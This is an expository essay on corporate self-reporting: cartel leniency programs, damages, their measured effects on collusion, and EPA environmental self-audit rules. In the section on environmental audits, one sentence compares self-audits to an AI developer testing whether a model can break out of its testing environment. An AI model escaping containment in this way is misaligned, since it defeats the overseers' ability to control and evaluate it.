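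The European Commission can't send anyone to prison, so it relies on heavy fines. Hammond said in 2004 that latecomers in the United States often paid 30% or more of the revenue they earned from the price-fixed product over the life of the cartel, and that latecomers in Europe could expect to pay much more. In his view, an authority that relies on fines alone may not attract applicants unless its fines are comparably severe.

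### What immunity leaves in place

Immunity from prosecution doesn't protect a company from its customers' claims for triple damages, and under American law each cartel member is liable for the harm done by all of them. Suppose five companies each overcharge their own customers by $10 million. The total loss is $50 million, the tripled damages are $150 million, and the customers could try to collect all of it from the one company that confessed. Scarborough, Ballard and Tyson observe in *Amnesty And Its Punishments* that these suits can hurt a company more than the criminal case would. They add that by cooperating fully with prosecutors, a company often ensures that its customers get the evidence they need to win.

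The Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004 (ACPERA) limits a confessor's liability to the damage from its own sales, which in this example would cut what the company owes to $10 million. In return, the company has to give the people suing it "satisfactory cooperation". The Act was due to expire in 2020, but Congress made it permanent that October.

Lawyers complained that the Act left "satisfactory cooperation" unclear. The Division has since published its own view of the term and offers to tell the court how well an applicant has cooperated with prosecutors. But an applicant still can't be sure when it confesses that its damages will be reduced. Similar but greater uncertainty weakened the 1978 policy.

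In the EU, victims can claim full compensation but not triple damages. Directive 2014/104/EU, the Damages Directive, also protects companies that confess. Courts can't order disclosure of a company's leniency statement, and a company with immunity is normally liable only to its own direct and indirect customers and suppliers. Other victims can claim from it only if they can't get full compensation from the rest of the cartel. According to the ICC, damages suits are nevertheless becoming more common in Europe, and the risk of being sued is a major factor in companies' decisions about whether to confess.

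Leniency for a cartel doesn't cover other crimes. UBS, a Swiss bank, was the leniency applicant in the American investigations into the manipulation of bank rates, but prosecutors still charged it with a different offense. Klawiter writes that the charge, and the Antitrust Division's later statement that leniency covers only antitrust crimes, alarmed defense lawyers.

Companies in international cartels have a further problem, because each authority runs its own program. More than 50 jurisdictions now offer leniency, and a marker from one doesn't count in another. Suppose four countries would each fine a company $25 million. If the company is first to confess in only one of them, the other three could still fine it up to $75 million in total for the cartel it has admitted to. It therefore has to apply almost everywhere at once and describe the same cartel in every application. ICC warns that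 a company whose applications differ in scope could receive immunity in one country and a fine in another.

The EU has a partial remedy for cartels that affect more than three member states. A company that has filed a full application with the Commission can send summary applications to national authorities. Each one holds the company's place in that country's queue, and the company gets more time to complete the application if the national authority takes up the case. But national authorities assess these applications independently and don't have to follow the Commission's reading of the facts.

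Even a company that is the first to confess in every country has to prepare documents for several authorities and fly executives around the world for interviews, and it may face damages claims in several countries. Authorities have tried to reduce this burden. In an investigation into a marine hose cartel, executives sentenced in both Britain and the United States could serve their two terms at the same time in one country. In 2020 the International Competition Network published guidance on how authorities can coordinate their investigations and share an applicant's information with the applicant's consent. The guidance is voluntary, so a company still needs a separate promise of immunity from every authority that could fine it.

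## Whether cartel leniency brings more confessions and fewer cartels

Authorities can easily count confessions. Germany's cartel office received 122 leniency applications between 2000 and 2005, and South Africa's program was receiving about three a month by 2009. Harrington and Chang (2015) report in *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?* that in the week before Spain's program opened in June 2008, cartel members were "literally lining up outside the doors" of the competition authority. But these programs are meant to reduce the number of cartels, and nobody knows that number because only discovered cartels can be counted.

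If an authority's cartel convictions double, it may have become twice as good at finding cartels, or there may be twice as many cartels. A leniency program that is too generous would produce a steady stream of confessions and more cartels. Spagnolo calls a program exploitable if its discounts are so large that companies profit from colluding, confessing and colluding again.

### Estimating the cartels nobody found

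Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tried to solve this problem by looking at when cartels were discovered. He used every indictment and information (a charge that prosecutors file without a grand jury) that the US Department of Justice issued against cartels between 1985 and 2005. This period includes several years on either side of August 1993, when the Antitrust Division made immunity automatic for early confessors. He then modeled how the number of discoveries should move if leniency changed the rates at which cartels form, collapse and are discovered.

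Better detection alone can make discoveries jump and then partly fall, to a level still above the old one. Suppose there are 1,000 industries. Each year, 5% of the industries without a cartel form one, 15% of existing cartels collapse unnoticed, and the authority discovers another 5%. The number of cartels settles at 200, and the authority finds 10 a year. A leniency program then doubles the discovery rate to 10%, so the authority finds 20 in the first year. Cartels now end faster than new ones form, so their number falls to about 167, and the authority finds about 17 a year.

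If the program also deters companies from forming cartels, so that only 2% of industries form one each year, the number of cartels falls to about 74. The authority then finds about 7 a year, fewer than before the program began. So a jump in discoveries suggests better detection, and a later fall below the old level suggests that fewer cartels are forming.

Discoveries did rise around the American change and then fall, and Miller concludes that his tests are consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. Marvão's *The EU Leniency Programme and Recidivism* (2014) describes the later level in Miller's data as about the same as before the program. That seems to be weaker evidence of deterrence, but it would still be encouraging if detection stayed better. In the example, if the authority finds 10% of cartels a year and discovers only 10, there must be 100 cartels, half the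 original number.

The same rise and fall could also have occurred if detection improved only briefly. The program might have exposed a backlog of old cartels, whose members had been waiting for a safe way to confess, and changed little afterwards.

Miller's evidence also comes from one country and one date, with no similar country for comparison. American fines rose steeply a few years after 1993, which would also deter cartels and so reduce later discoveries. If the Division moved staff from small local cases to large international ones, it would charge fewer cartels even if there were just as many. In a master's thesis, Frisch applied Miller's method to Dutch cartels convicted between 1998 and 2015. He found signs of better detection and of less stable cartels, but only partial evidence of deterrence.

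The results for the European Union's first program, which began in 1996, are less favorable. In *An empirical study of the European corporate leniency program*, Brenner (2009) studied 61 cartels that the European Commission fined between 1990 and 2003. Investigation and prosecution took about a year and a half less under the program, and he concludes that the Commission was better informed about what the cartels had done. Confessions therefore helped the Commission win cases.

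Brenner then looked for two signs that the program was breaking up cartels, and found neither. The first was a rise in the number of cartels the Commission detected. The second was a temporary rise in the average age of those cartels. If leniency frightens cartel members, the least stable cartels collapse first, and those left for the authority to find are more stable and tend to be older.

His result is weak evidence that the program failed, because 61 cases is a small sample and many of them began before 1996. His data also end soon after the Commission's 2002 reform, which made it clearer who would qualify for immunity and stopped excluding companies that had instigated a cartel. Hoang and colleagues (2014) examined the Commission's decisions from 2000 to 2011 and found that the reform increased the number of self-reports, which resembles the American experience after 1993. An increase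 in self-reports does not by itself show that there were fewer cartels.

### Profit margins, mergers and shareholdings

A cartel raises prices without raising costs, so its members' profit margins should fall when it breaks up, even if no authority ever detects it. Dong, Massa and Žaldokas (2019), in *The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers*, therefore used margins to study the effect of leniency laws on cartels, including undetected ones. Countries adopted these laws at different times between 1990 and 2012, which allowed a comparison between countries that had just adopted one and countries that had not. They found that the laws reduced the gross margins of affected firms (what is left of sales revenue after the direct cost of the goods). An earlier version, Dong, Massa and Žaldokas (2014), *Busted! Now What?*, also found that the laws led to more cartel convictions.

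An increase in cartels would not easily explain why convictions rose while margins fell. I think this is better evidence of deterrence than the number of cartels discovered. But governments choose when to pass leniency laws, and a government that passes one may be getting tougher on business in other ways at the same time. If it also raises fines or opens its markets to imports, margins may fall for those reasons.

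However, Dong and colleagues found that firms merged more often after the laws passed, and that these mergers hurt businesses further down the supply chain. Merging lets competitors legally set a single price, which would be illegal if they did it by agreement. They conclude that mergers partly undid the benefit of leniency, and that strong merger review might be a prerequisite for tougher enforcement against collusion.

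Companies can also get some of the benefits of a cartel by buying a minority stake in a rival instead of merging with it. If company A owns 20% of company B, and A cuts its price and takes $10 million of profit from B, A loses $2 million of that through its shares, so it has less reason to start a price war. *The Anticompetitive Effect of Minority Share Acquisitions* (Heim, Hüschelrath and colleagues, 2022) found, in data from 63 countries, that companies immediately bought more minority stakes in domestic rivals once their country introduced a leniency program.

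The increase appeared only in countries whose leniency program was deemed effective, and only for stakes in domestic competitors. Purchases of stakes in foreign firms or non-competitors did not change. A general boom in share buying would probably have increased those too, so the pattern suggests that leniency made cartels harder to sustain and that companies then bought stakes in competitors as a substitute.

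### Cartels in the laboratory

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can see every cartel, including those that a real authority would miss. Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory Evidence on the Effectiveness of Corporate Leniency Programs*, put 156 students into groups of three, and each group acted as three competing firms for at least 20 rounds. In every round, each student chose a whole-number price between 101 and 110. The student with the lowest price won the market and earned that price minus 100, and students who tied for lowest split this amount. If all three chose 110, each earned 3.33 points, but if one chose 109 instead, that student earned 9 points and the others earned nothing.

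The experiment had four versions. In the first, the students couldn't communicate. In the second, if all three members of a group agreed to discuss prices, they could do so for up to a minute and counted as a cartel. The third added an antitrust authority, which had a 15% chance of catching a cartel in each round and fined every member 10% of its revenue in that round. In the fourth, members could also report their own cartel for a fee of one point. The first to report paid no fine, the second paid half and the third paid in full.

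| | Rounds in which a group formed a cartel | Rounds with a market price above 101 | Cartels in which a member undercut the agreed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | – | 47% | – |
| Communication | 47% | 60% | 72% |
| Communication and fines | 27% | 50% | 75% |
| Communication, fines and leniency | 13% | 16% | 97% |

Adding leniency halved the number of cartels, and no cartel lasted more than one round. Members reported 78% of them. The students wanted to collude about as often under leniency as under fines alone, but all three members had to agree to form a cartel, and under leniency about 10% of the students refused in every round. No student did so in the other two versions, though the difference is too small to rule out chance.

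The students' reasons for reporting only partly match the theory. A student who undercut the others at 109 had revenue of 109 and risked a fine of 10.9. With a 15% chance of detection, the expected loss was about 1.6 points even if nobody else reported, so a report costing one point was worthwhile. Yet only 51% of the students who won the market by undercutting reported. About a third of those who lost the market also reported, although they had no revenue and therefore no fine to avoid. They seem to have paid a point to punish the student who had cheated them.

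Hinloopen and Soetevent let their students communicate only by submitting a range of acceptable prices, so that nobody could bring in outside inducements, such as an offer to buy the others a beer. Real cartel members can talk freely, sometimes for years. Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek (2020), in *Leniency Programs and the Design of Antitrust*, let their subjects communicate freely and did not find much effect from leniency. This is a serious problem for the more hopeful experiments, because companies would use free conversation to build the trust that leniency is supposed to destroy.

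Subjects may also coordinate in ways the rules don't cover. A second experiment, Hinloopen and Soetevent's *From overt to tacit collusion* (2008), gave evidence of this. When an authority goes after explicit agreements, people may turn to tacit collusion, where each keeps their price high because they expect the others to do the same. Leniency doesn't help against tacit collusion, because there is no meeting or message to confess to.

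*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment that compared ordinary fines, leniency, and a reward for the cartel member who reported, paid from the other members' fines. Fines alone reduced the number of cartels but raised the remaining cartels' prices. Leniency reduced the number further, but the cartels that still formed were more stable. Prices fell only when subjects could earn a reward for reporting.

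Surviving cartels might charge more for two likely reasons. Cautious groups drop out first, leaving those whose members trust one another most. The threat of being reported also helps deter cheating, because members may report a cheat even at a loss to themselves, as the students who gave up a point to punish their partners suggest. In Hinloopen and Soetevent's first experiment, however, the cartels that formed under leniency charged somewhat less than the others, although the difference could have been due to chance. The laboratory evidence therefore supports a fall in the number of cartels better than a fall in the prices of those that remain.

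In later work, Bigoni and her colleagues also found that leniency can reduce collusion even if the authority has no chance of catching a cartel by itself. Under the rule from the section on when confessing is cheaper than silence, a violator should confess only if it fears discovery. For a cartel member, the fear that a partner will talk can be enough. Chowdhury and Wandschneider (2018) found that leniency is more effective when detection is rare and fines are high than when detection is frequent and fines are low.

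Other experiments test particular rules. The American program refuses immunity to a cartel's leader, and Clemens and Rau (2019) found that excluding ringleaders led firms to become ringleaders. One possible reason is that a company that can't get immunity is a safer partner, since the others know it has less to gain by confessing. Kim and Noussair found that leniency exposed more cartels without reducing the number that formed, and that extending immunity to more than one firm did not help.

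### Confessions from cartels that were already dying

A confession does the most good when it stops a cartel that would otherwise have continued. Stephan (2009), in *An Empirical Assessment of the European Leniency Notice*, found that the European Commission's 1996 leniency program largely failed to attract members of active cartels. The Commission mostly gave immunity and reduced fines in cases where the cartel was failing or had already failed.

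Most of these cases also began after a US Department of Justice investigation into the same conduct, or at about the same time. This suggests that the companies confessed to the EU because US investigators had found them or were about to. In the cases that only the EU pursued, all but one of the cartels had failed before being reported.

*Is There Really a Race to the Enforcer's Door?* (Gärtner and Zhou, 2012) examined 16 years of Commission decisions and found that companies often apply for leniency long after their cartel has collapsed. Zhou told Harrington and Chang that anyone had applied before the cartel ended in only 13 of 110 Commission cases with a successful leniency applicant. Long delays don't fit Spagnolo's theory, in which a company undercuts its partners and reports them on the same day, so that leniency causes the collapse.

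Punishing a cartel that has already ended still has some value, because customers can seek damages and companies learn that they can be punished for old offenses. Whether it is worth the effort depends on what else the authority's staff could have done. Harrington and Chang modeled leniency cases and the authority's other work as drawing on the same budget, and found that leniency can result in more cartels. Earlier models, which generally concluded that leniency reduces collusion, assumed that a leniency program leaves the authority's other work unchanged.

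Suppose there are 1,000 cartels, and 100 collapse each year for reasons unrelated to enforcement. The authority discovers one in five, so it has 200 cases, 180 against active cartels and 20 against collapsed ones. It wins half of them, shutting down 90 active cartels. Now suppose it introduces leniency, and a member of each of the 100 collapsing cartels confesses. The authority wins all 100 of those cases, but the same staff must now handle 280 cases instead of 200, including the 180 against active cartels.

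If a leniency case takes as much work as any other, the workload rises from 200 cases to 280. Assume that the chance of winning an ordinary case falls in proportion, from 50% to about 36%. The authority then shuts down only 64 active cartels. Its total convictions rise from 100 to 164, which makes its annual report look much better, but 26 more active cartels escape conviction.

The outcome depends on how much work a leniency case takes. If it takes a tenth as much as an ordinary case, the workload falls slightly, to the equivalent of 190 cases, and the authority shuts down about 95 active cartels. The break-even point in this example is one-fifth, the same as the share of cartels the authority was already pursuing. Before leniency, 100 dying cartels therefore created 20 cases' worth of work.

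But leniency can also deter cartels. The members of a dying cartel had a 10% chance of paying a fine without leniency, but with it, one of them confesses and the others are certain to pay. Fewer companies will join a cartel if they expect this, provided that the fines are large. Harrington and Chang therefore predict that leniency leads to more cartels where fines are low and leniency cases take nearly as much work as other cases. They predict fewer cartels where the authority can process confessions with little work, or where its enforcement was so weak beforehand that there were few other cases to displace.

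They think the bad combination is plausible. When they wrote, the maximum fine in Chile was about $25 million per company, and its authorities were pursuing a suspected cartel in a chicken market with annual sales of around $1 billion. Mexico's maximum had been about $7 million until 2011. The European Commission at one stage had about 60 staff for 50 cartels, and a former chief economist there said that leniency cases seemed as long and involved as others. Brenner found that cases became a year and a half shorter, which is evidence against the economist's view, at least for the early program, though shorter cases don't necessarily take fewer staff.

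The model also predicts that leniency affects cartels differently depending on their stability. Members of an unstable cartel worry about a race to confess when it falls apart, so leniency frightens them. Members of a very stable cartel expect no such race and worry only that the authority will find them without a confession. If leniency has weakened the authority's own detection work, they are safer than before. In the model's numerical examples, leniency can shorten the life of the weakest cartels and lengthen that of the strongest.

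### Large discounts and repeat offenders

A leniency program relies on the threat that companies that don't confess first will pay the full fine, but in Europe many of them pay less. According to FREE Policy Briefs' *Repeat Offenders*, 52% of convicted cartel members received a leniency reduction, and the average reduction was 45%. Marvão and Spagnolo later called the effect of such widespread discounts "leniency inflation". A company that can expect a good discount for coming second or third has less reason to confess quickly.

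Marvão's 2016 analysis of the Commission's cartel cases from 1996 to 2014 found that companies that report first receive generous reductions, as the program intends, but that repeat offenders also receive larger reductions. Some companies may be learning to use the program to their advantage, which is what Spagnolo means by "exploitable". Jiménez and his co-authors found that repeat offenders were more likely to apply for leniency under the Commission's 2002 rules than under its 1996 or 2006 rules.

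A less sinister possibility is that companies that have been through the process before know what evidence the Commission wants and have lawyers who can assemble it quickly, and the Commission reduces fines for useful evidence. To an investigator, such a company has earned its discount. But companies can also foresee the discount when deciding whether to join another cartel. Marvão and Spagnolo found something similar in the United States, where individuals involved in more than one cartel were less likely to go to prison.

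### The fall in applications

By the mid-2010s, leniency applications were falling in many jurisdictions, and competition authorities had begun to worry about how much they depended on them. The fall was still a concern in Europe in October 2021, when Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said it would take "a very hopeful view of human nature" to believe that cartels had nearly disappeared.

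However, a successful program should eventually receive fewer confessions. In the example based on Miller's model, discoveries rise at first and then fall as fewer companies form cartels. Falling applications could therefore mean either that a program has worked or that it has stopped working. Telling which requires evidence that doesn't depend on confessions, such as profit margins or the number of cartels that inspectors find when they pick industries at random.

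Another explanation is that confessing has become more expensive because damages suits have become more common in Europe. Suppose a company would pay a $100 million fine and $30 million in damages if discovered, and puts the chance of discovery at 30%. Silence costs it $39 million on average, while confessing costs $30 million because immunity removes the fine but not the damages, so the company does better to confess. If the damages rise to $50 million, silence costs $45 million on average and confessing costs $50 million, so the company keeps quiet.

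In the United States, however, applications soared in the 1990s even though customers could sue for triple damages. So damages suits can discourage confessions without stopping them, and they probably matter most where fines are modest. An experiment by Bodnar and colleagues (2023) found that damages claims reduced the number of cartels but made the remaining ones more stable. This added stability disappeared when the rules protected the confessing company from paying damages, which suggests that a government can keep the deterrent and still encourage confession.

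The spread of leniency programs may also have made applying more burdensome, because a member of an international cartel may now have to file in dozens of jurisdictions. This fits the timing of the decline, since most of the programs are recent. But a cartel of local building firms needs only one filing, so if multiple filings were the main cause, applications from purely domestic cartels should not have fallen.

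Weaker detection would have the same effect as higher damages. The company with $30 million of damages would also keep quiet if its estimate of the chance of discovery fell from 30% to 20%. US Senator Richard Blumenthal told the Antitrust Division in 2013 that he feared the leniency program's success, combined with tight budgets, would lead the Division to pursue only companies that came forward. He added that some of the worst cartels may have nobody willing to come forward.

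This explanation is the most worrying because the program causes the problem. Confessions take fewer resources to obtain than evidence from inspections, so an authority under pressure does fewer inspections. Companies eventually notice and mostly stop confessing. The authority can't easily tell whether applicants stayed away because damages rose or because they stopped fearing inspections, but it can increase inspections and see whether applications recover.

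### Whether employee rewards help or undercut leniency

The whistleblower rewards that the US Antitrust Division introduced in 2025 are another way to make companies more afraid of discovery, because every employee who knows about a cartel becomes a possible informant.

Small changes in employees' behavior could be enough to make a company confess. A company that faces a $100 million fine and $30 million in damages gains from immunity only if its chance of discovery is above about 23%, so at 20% it stays silent. If five employees know about the cartel and the reward gives each a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of discovery rises to about 24%, so the company should confess.

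Critics can reply that rewards divert reports from a company's internal hotline to prosecutors. The company then never hears of the cartel and can't apply for leniency. The Division still learns about it, but from one person who knows only part of it, and without the documents and cooperating witnesses that a leniency applicant must supply. A tip also rules out automatic immunity for the company.

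A company that hears of a possible tip to prosecutors usually still has good reason to confess, though some companies might conclude that there is no longer any point. If the tip is strong, prosecutors will probably reach the company anyway, and staying silent only gives a cartel partner time to confess first. If the tip is weak, the company can still apply for leniency through the route that leaves prosecutors more discretion.

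Which side is right depends on why companies stay silent. If senior managers know about a cartel and hope nobody finds out, rewards make their silence riskier and should bring more applications. This is the case in cartels run from the top, which probably account for more of the confessions that authorities are missing. If senior managers don't know, and would have confessed once the hotline told them, rewards may replace a full confession with a less complete one. This is more likely at big companies with good compliance departments, which probably account for more of the confessions that authorities already receive.

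There is little evidence yet. The first award shows that the Division will pay, but one case can't show how the number of leniency applications has changed. In the experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, only rewards brought prices down, which is encouraging for rewards in general. But those rewards went to cartel members, who could also escape a fine by reporting. An employee who reports risks losing their job, and how much companies come to fear their own staff will probably depend on whether the money outweighs that risk.

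## Environmental self-audits and the choice between privilege and reduced fines

Companies that fix prices know they are doing it, but a company that breaks an environmental rule often doesn't, because the rules are technical and a leaking valve or an unfiled form can go unnoticed for years. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) gives the example of Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at four plants in Texas and collected 4 to 7 million measurements. A company like this has to audit itself before it can report a violation, much as an AI developer may have to test a model to learn that it can break out of its testing environment.

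An audit also helps the authorities find violations. The brewer Coors paid for a costly environmental review of its plant in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that beer spilled during brewing was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. When it disclosed the results, the state health department sought more than $1 million in fines for emissions it would never have known about without the review. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) write in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that cases like this led companies to call for legal protection.

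### Why a company might prefer not to know

Suppose a factory has a leak that does $100,000 of harm and would cost $70,000 to repair. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's example, the regulator catches 15% of violators that haven't audited themselves and 30% of those that have, because an audit leaves documents and can prompt an employee to blow the whistle. The regulator has to set the fine at about $333,000 so that a factory that knows about its leak expects to pay $100,000, the full amount of the harm. A factory that has audited itself then repairs the leak. But a factory that hasn't audited itself expects to pay only $50,000, which is less than the cost of the repair, so it does better not to audit.

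Repairing some leaks costs more than the harm they cause. If the repair costs $150,000, the factory won't fix the leak even if it knows about it, so the audit's only effect is to raise the factory's expected fine from $50,000 to $100,000.

Doubling the fine to $667,000 doesn't solve the problem. A factory that hasn't looked for leaks now expects to pay $100,000 in fines, so it has good reason to find and fix the leak that costs $70,000 to repair. But a factory that finds the leak that costs $150,000 to repair faces an expected fine of $200,000 if it does nothing. It therefore pays for a repair that costs more than the harm, and would have been better off not knowing about the leak. No single fine gives the factory the right reasons both to look for leaks and to repair them.

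Pfaff and Sanchirico propose smaller fines for companies that have audited themselves than for companies that haven't. They also suggest three kinds of evidence the regulator could use to tell the two groups apart, since it usually can't do so directly.

The regulator could consider how it found the violation. In their example, documents from an audit help the regulator catch 70% of the violators it catches that have audited themselves, but only 20% of the others. If the fine is $133,000 when such a document turns up and $800,000 when none does, both types of factory expect to pay $100,000, so looking costs nothing extra. (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the sums only work with one and a third.)

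The regulator could instead reward disclosure by charging $100,000 to a factory that reports its leak and $667,000 to a factory whose leak the regulator catches. A factory that finds the leak that is cheap to repair repairs it, and a factory that finds the expensive one reports it and pays $100,000. Apart from the cost of the audit, neither is worse off for having looked.

The least familiar of the three is to punish ignorance. The regulator would add a penalty whenever it found harm that the company would have repaired if it had known about it. Criminal law usually does the opposite and punishes a company more severely if it knew about the harm.

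Rewarding disclosure is the closest of these to what governments have tried, but Pfaff and Sanchirico have doubts about it. A company might disclose its milder violations in the hope that inspectors will then leave it alone and miss its worst ones. A company that hasn't looked for violations might even invent some moderate ones to distract the regulator.

### State privileges and the federal Audit Policy

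American governments took two competing approaches to environmental self-audits in the 1990s. Oregon passed the first state audit privilege law in 1993, and other states soon followed. By August 2001, according to a list that Pfaff and Sanchirico reproduce, 26 states had laws protecting companies that audited themselves. Five offered only a privilege for audit documents. Rhode Island offered only immunity from penalties for violations that companies disclosed and corrected. The other 20 offered both.

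In the factory example, a perfect privilege, under which audits never helped the regulator, would solve the problem. The chance of catching a violator would stay at 15% whether or not it had audited itself, and a single fine of $667,000 would give it good reasons both to audit and to make sensible repairs. But a privilege for documents can't stop an employee from talking. The solution would also work only if the legislature raised fines to match, which companies calling for privilege were not requesting.

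EPA rejected both privilege and immunity. It announced its own incentives in an interim policy in April 1995, issued the final Audit Policy that December and revised it in 2000. Under the policy, audit evidence remains available, and EPA waives the punitive part of the civil penalty but not the part that recovers what the company saved by breaking the rule.

The Audit Policy has nine conditions.

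| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | The company found the violation through an audit or a compliance program |
| Voluntary discovery | No law, permit or settlement required the check that revealed it |
| Prompt disclosure | The company reported it within 21 days of discovery |
| Independent discovery | The report came before notice of an inspection, investigation or lawsuit |
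| Correction | The company corrected the violation and remedied any harm within 60 days of discovery, unless there were technical obstacles |
| No recurrence | The company identified the cause and took steps to prevent it happening again |
| No repeat violations | No same or closely related violation at the site in the past three years, and no pattern of them at the parent company's sites in the past five |
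| No excluded violation | The violation caused no serious harm or imminent danger, and did not breach an order or a settlement |
| Cooperation | The company gives EPA the documents and help it asks for |

EPA still waives 75% of the punitive part of the fine for a company that fails only the first condition. It also will not recommend criminal prosecution of a company that acts in good faith, as long as no actual harm has occurred.

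The disclosure deadline is tight for a large company. The original policy allowed 10 days, which EPA extended to 21 in 2000. EHS Daily Advisor notes that the period begins when any officer, director, employee or agent of the site has reasonable grounds to believe there is a violation. A company could therefore lose its discount if a technician sees a suspicious reading and tells nobody for three weeks.

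Critics pointed out that the Audit Policy is only a guideline for EPA's own staff and contains no enforceable promise. The Justice Department's cartel program attracted far more applicants once it made immunity automatic for companies that qualified, and EPA has moved in the same direction, at least for simple cases. In December 2015 EPA launched eDisclosure, an online portal that processes routine disclosures automatically. According to Crowell & Moring's *EPA Unveils Significant Changes to Its Audit Policy Procedures*, the portal sorts disclosures into two tiers by the type of violation and whether the company meets all the conditions. Companies in Tier 1 automatically receive an electronic notice of determination, while those in Tier 2 don't, so they have less certainty about what penalty reduction they will get for disclosing.

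As of mid-2026 the Audit Policy was still in force, with EPA publishing its conditions and taking disclosures through the portal. A separate version gives companies that have recently bought a plant more flexibility over when to disclose violations they inherited, according to ArentFox Schiff's *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*.

### The dispute over privilege

The best argument for privilege is that engineers and auditors need to write candidly. An auditor who expects a prosecutor to read the report has a reason to describe a corroded tank as an "area for further review", so the manager deciding whether to replace the tank learns less. The usual legal protections don't help much. FindLaw explains that attorney-client privilege and the protection for lawyers' working papers fit routine audits badly, because companies conduct these audits in the ordinary course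 of business, not to prepare for a lawsuit. Involving a lawyer in every audit is also expensive, and the procedures for keeping the privilege are cumbersome.

Privilege can also encourage audits by companies that would never report their violations. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, describes a model by Friesen in which a company pays for an audit only if it intends to repair what it finds, though it won't always disclose the repair. If most companies behave this way, confidential audits still reduce pollution. Pfaff and Sanchirico similarly point out that EPA's Audit Policy gives nothing to a company that audits and makes repairs without disclosing them, though that outcome might well be a success for the regulator.

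The argument against privilege concerns companies that find a problem and don't fix it. If a company's audit finds solvent seeping toward a neighbor's well, and the company decides the repair is too expensive, the audit is the best evidence that it knew. A privilege hides that evidence from the neighbor as well as from the regulator. The Society of Environmental Journalists points its members to criticism from the 1990s, including Richard Dahl's article *Audit-Privilege Laws: The Right to Know Nothing?* The legal scholar Dana also argued in 1996 that protecting audits weakens a company's reasons to prevent and repair violations.

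A legislature can meet part of this objection by withdrawing the privilege from a company that finds a violation and doesn't promptly correct it. But the neighbor still has no record of harm that occurred before the repair, and the company's lawyers can't be sure the privilege will survive a dispute over how prompt the repair was.

Uncertainty may be the larger practical weakness, because a state can't bind federal courts. Adams and Reese's *Scope of Privilege for Environmental Compliance Audits* describes a 2021 case in Texas over alleged breaches of the federal Clean Air Act, in which the defendants argued that the state's audit law protected their emissions test reports. The federal judge accepted that the privilege existed under state law but held that it didn't apply in federal court, relying heavily on EPA's opposition to such privileges. EPA has also threatened to take back authority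 to enforce federal rules from states whose protections go too far. A company that audits itself relying on a state privilege may therefore find that the audit isn't protected if it is sued under federal law.

Guerrero and Innes compared industries in different states between 1989 and 2003 to see how privilege and immunity laws affected pollution. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution and government inspections, which they attribute to more self-auditing. More sweeping immunity increased both pollution and inspections. A company that expects to escape all penalties for a spill has less reason to maintain the equipment that prevents spills.

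These results support the case for privilege more strongly than the arguments alone might suggest, and they fit the theory that the main obstacle is getting companies to look for violations. But states chose whether to pass these laws. A state whose industries were already cleaning up may have found it easier to pass a modest privilege law, so the law may explain only part of the results.

### Fear of inspection and the decision to disclose

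EPA keeps records both on facilities that disclose violations under the Audit Policy and on those that don't, so researchers can compare the two groups, which they can't do with cartel programs. *Turning Themselves In* combined these records and found that facilities were more likely to disclose if inspectors had recently visited them, if they had recently faced an enforcement action, or if they belonged to a narrow group that an EPA initiative had singled out for closer scrutiny. Larger facilities also disclosed more.

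Stafford's results for hazardous waste sites support the same conclusion. Sites that inspectors had visited in more of the previous five years were more likely to disclose, and those they hadn't visited at all were less likely. She doesn't observe which sites had violations, so the pattern could partly arise because inspectors visit dirtier sites, which also have more to disclose. That explanation is less plausible for an EPA initiative that targets particular facilities, because the new attention comes from the agency's priorities, but it can't be ruled out, since EPA presumably chooses its targets for a reason.

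Both studies also compared the two kinds of state law. Immunity from penalties appears to increase disclosure, although the evidence in *Turning Themselves In* is weaker than Stafford's. Neither study found that audit privilege increases disclosure. This doesn't contradict Guerrero and Innes, because privilege makes auditing less risky but gives a company no reason to disclose what it finds. Privilege might be enough for a government that wants cleaner factories, but not for one that needs information about the violations.

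Few sites disclosed violations in any case. In 2001, according to Stafford, 5 in every 10,000 hazardous waste sites disclosed one. Inspectors visited 3% of the sites that year and found violations at about a third of those. Because inspectors choose their targets, the violation rate at uninspected sites was lower. But even if it were only a tenth as high, fewer than 2% of violators would have disclosed.

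Disclosure has grown more slowly since 2001 than EPA's announcements might suggest. EPA recorded 431 disclosures that year, some of them covering many sites. Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018) reports that disclosures had risen by 75% since the online portal opened, to about 545 a year. The two counts may not be comparable, but they suggest that easier filing raised disclosures only modestly above the 2001 level.

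### Mostly missing forms

By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and EPA presented this as evidence that the Audit Policy was working. An EPA newsletter highlighted 600 violations that the telephone company GTE had disclosed. Of these, 511 were failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites, most of them probably telephone switching stations. The other 89 were missing plans for dealing with diesel spills.

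Pfaff and Sanchirico checked whether GTE was typical. They compared 137 cases that companies disclosed between 1994 and 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, with more than 20,000 violations from EPA's ordinary enforcement in the same years. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations and 17% of the ones EPA found itself. Over half the disclosed violations, but almost none of EPA's own cases, concerned the provision of the emergency planning law that requires companies to notify the authorities of potential dangers.

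A missing form can matter because, if a warehouse full of acid catches fire, firefighters need to know what is inside. The form might be more useful to them than preventing a small leak elsewhere. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore also used fines to compare how serious violations were, taking the amount EPA proposed before any discount. The average was $5,674 for a disclosed violation, $17,800 in EPA's own administrative cases and $527,236 in the cases it took to court. Disclosed violations also tended to be less serious than others of the same kind. Of the ten provisions that companies most often disclosed breaking, eight allowed a comparison, and disclosed violations drew smaller fines in six of them.

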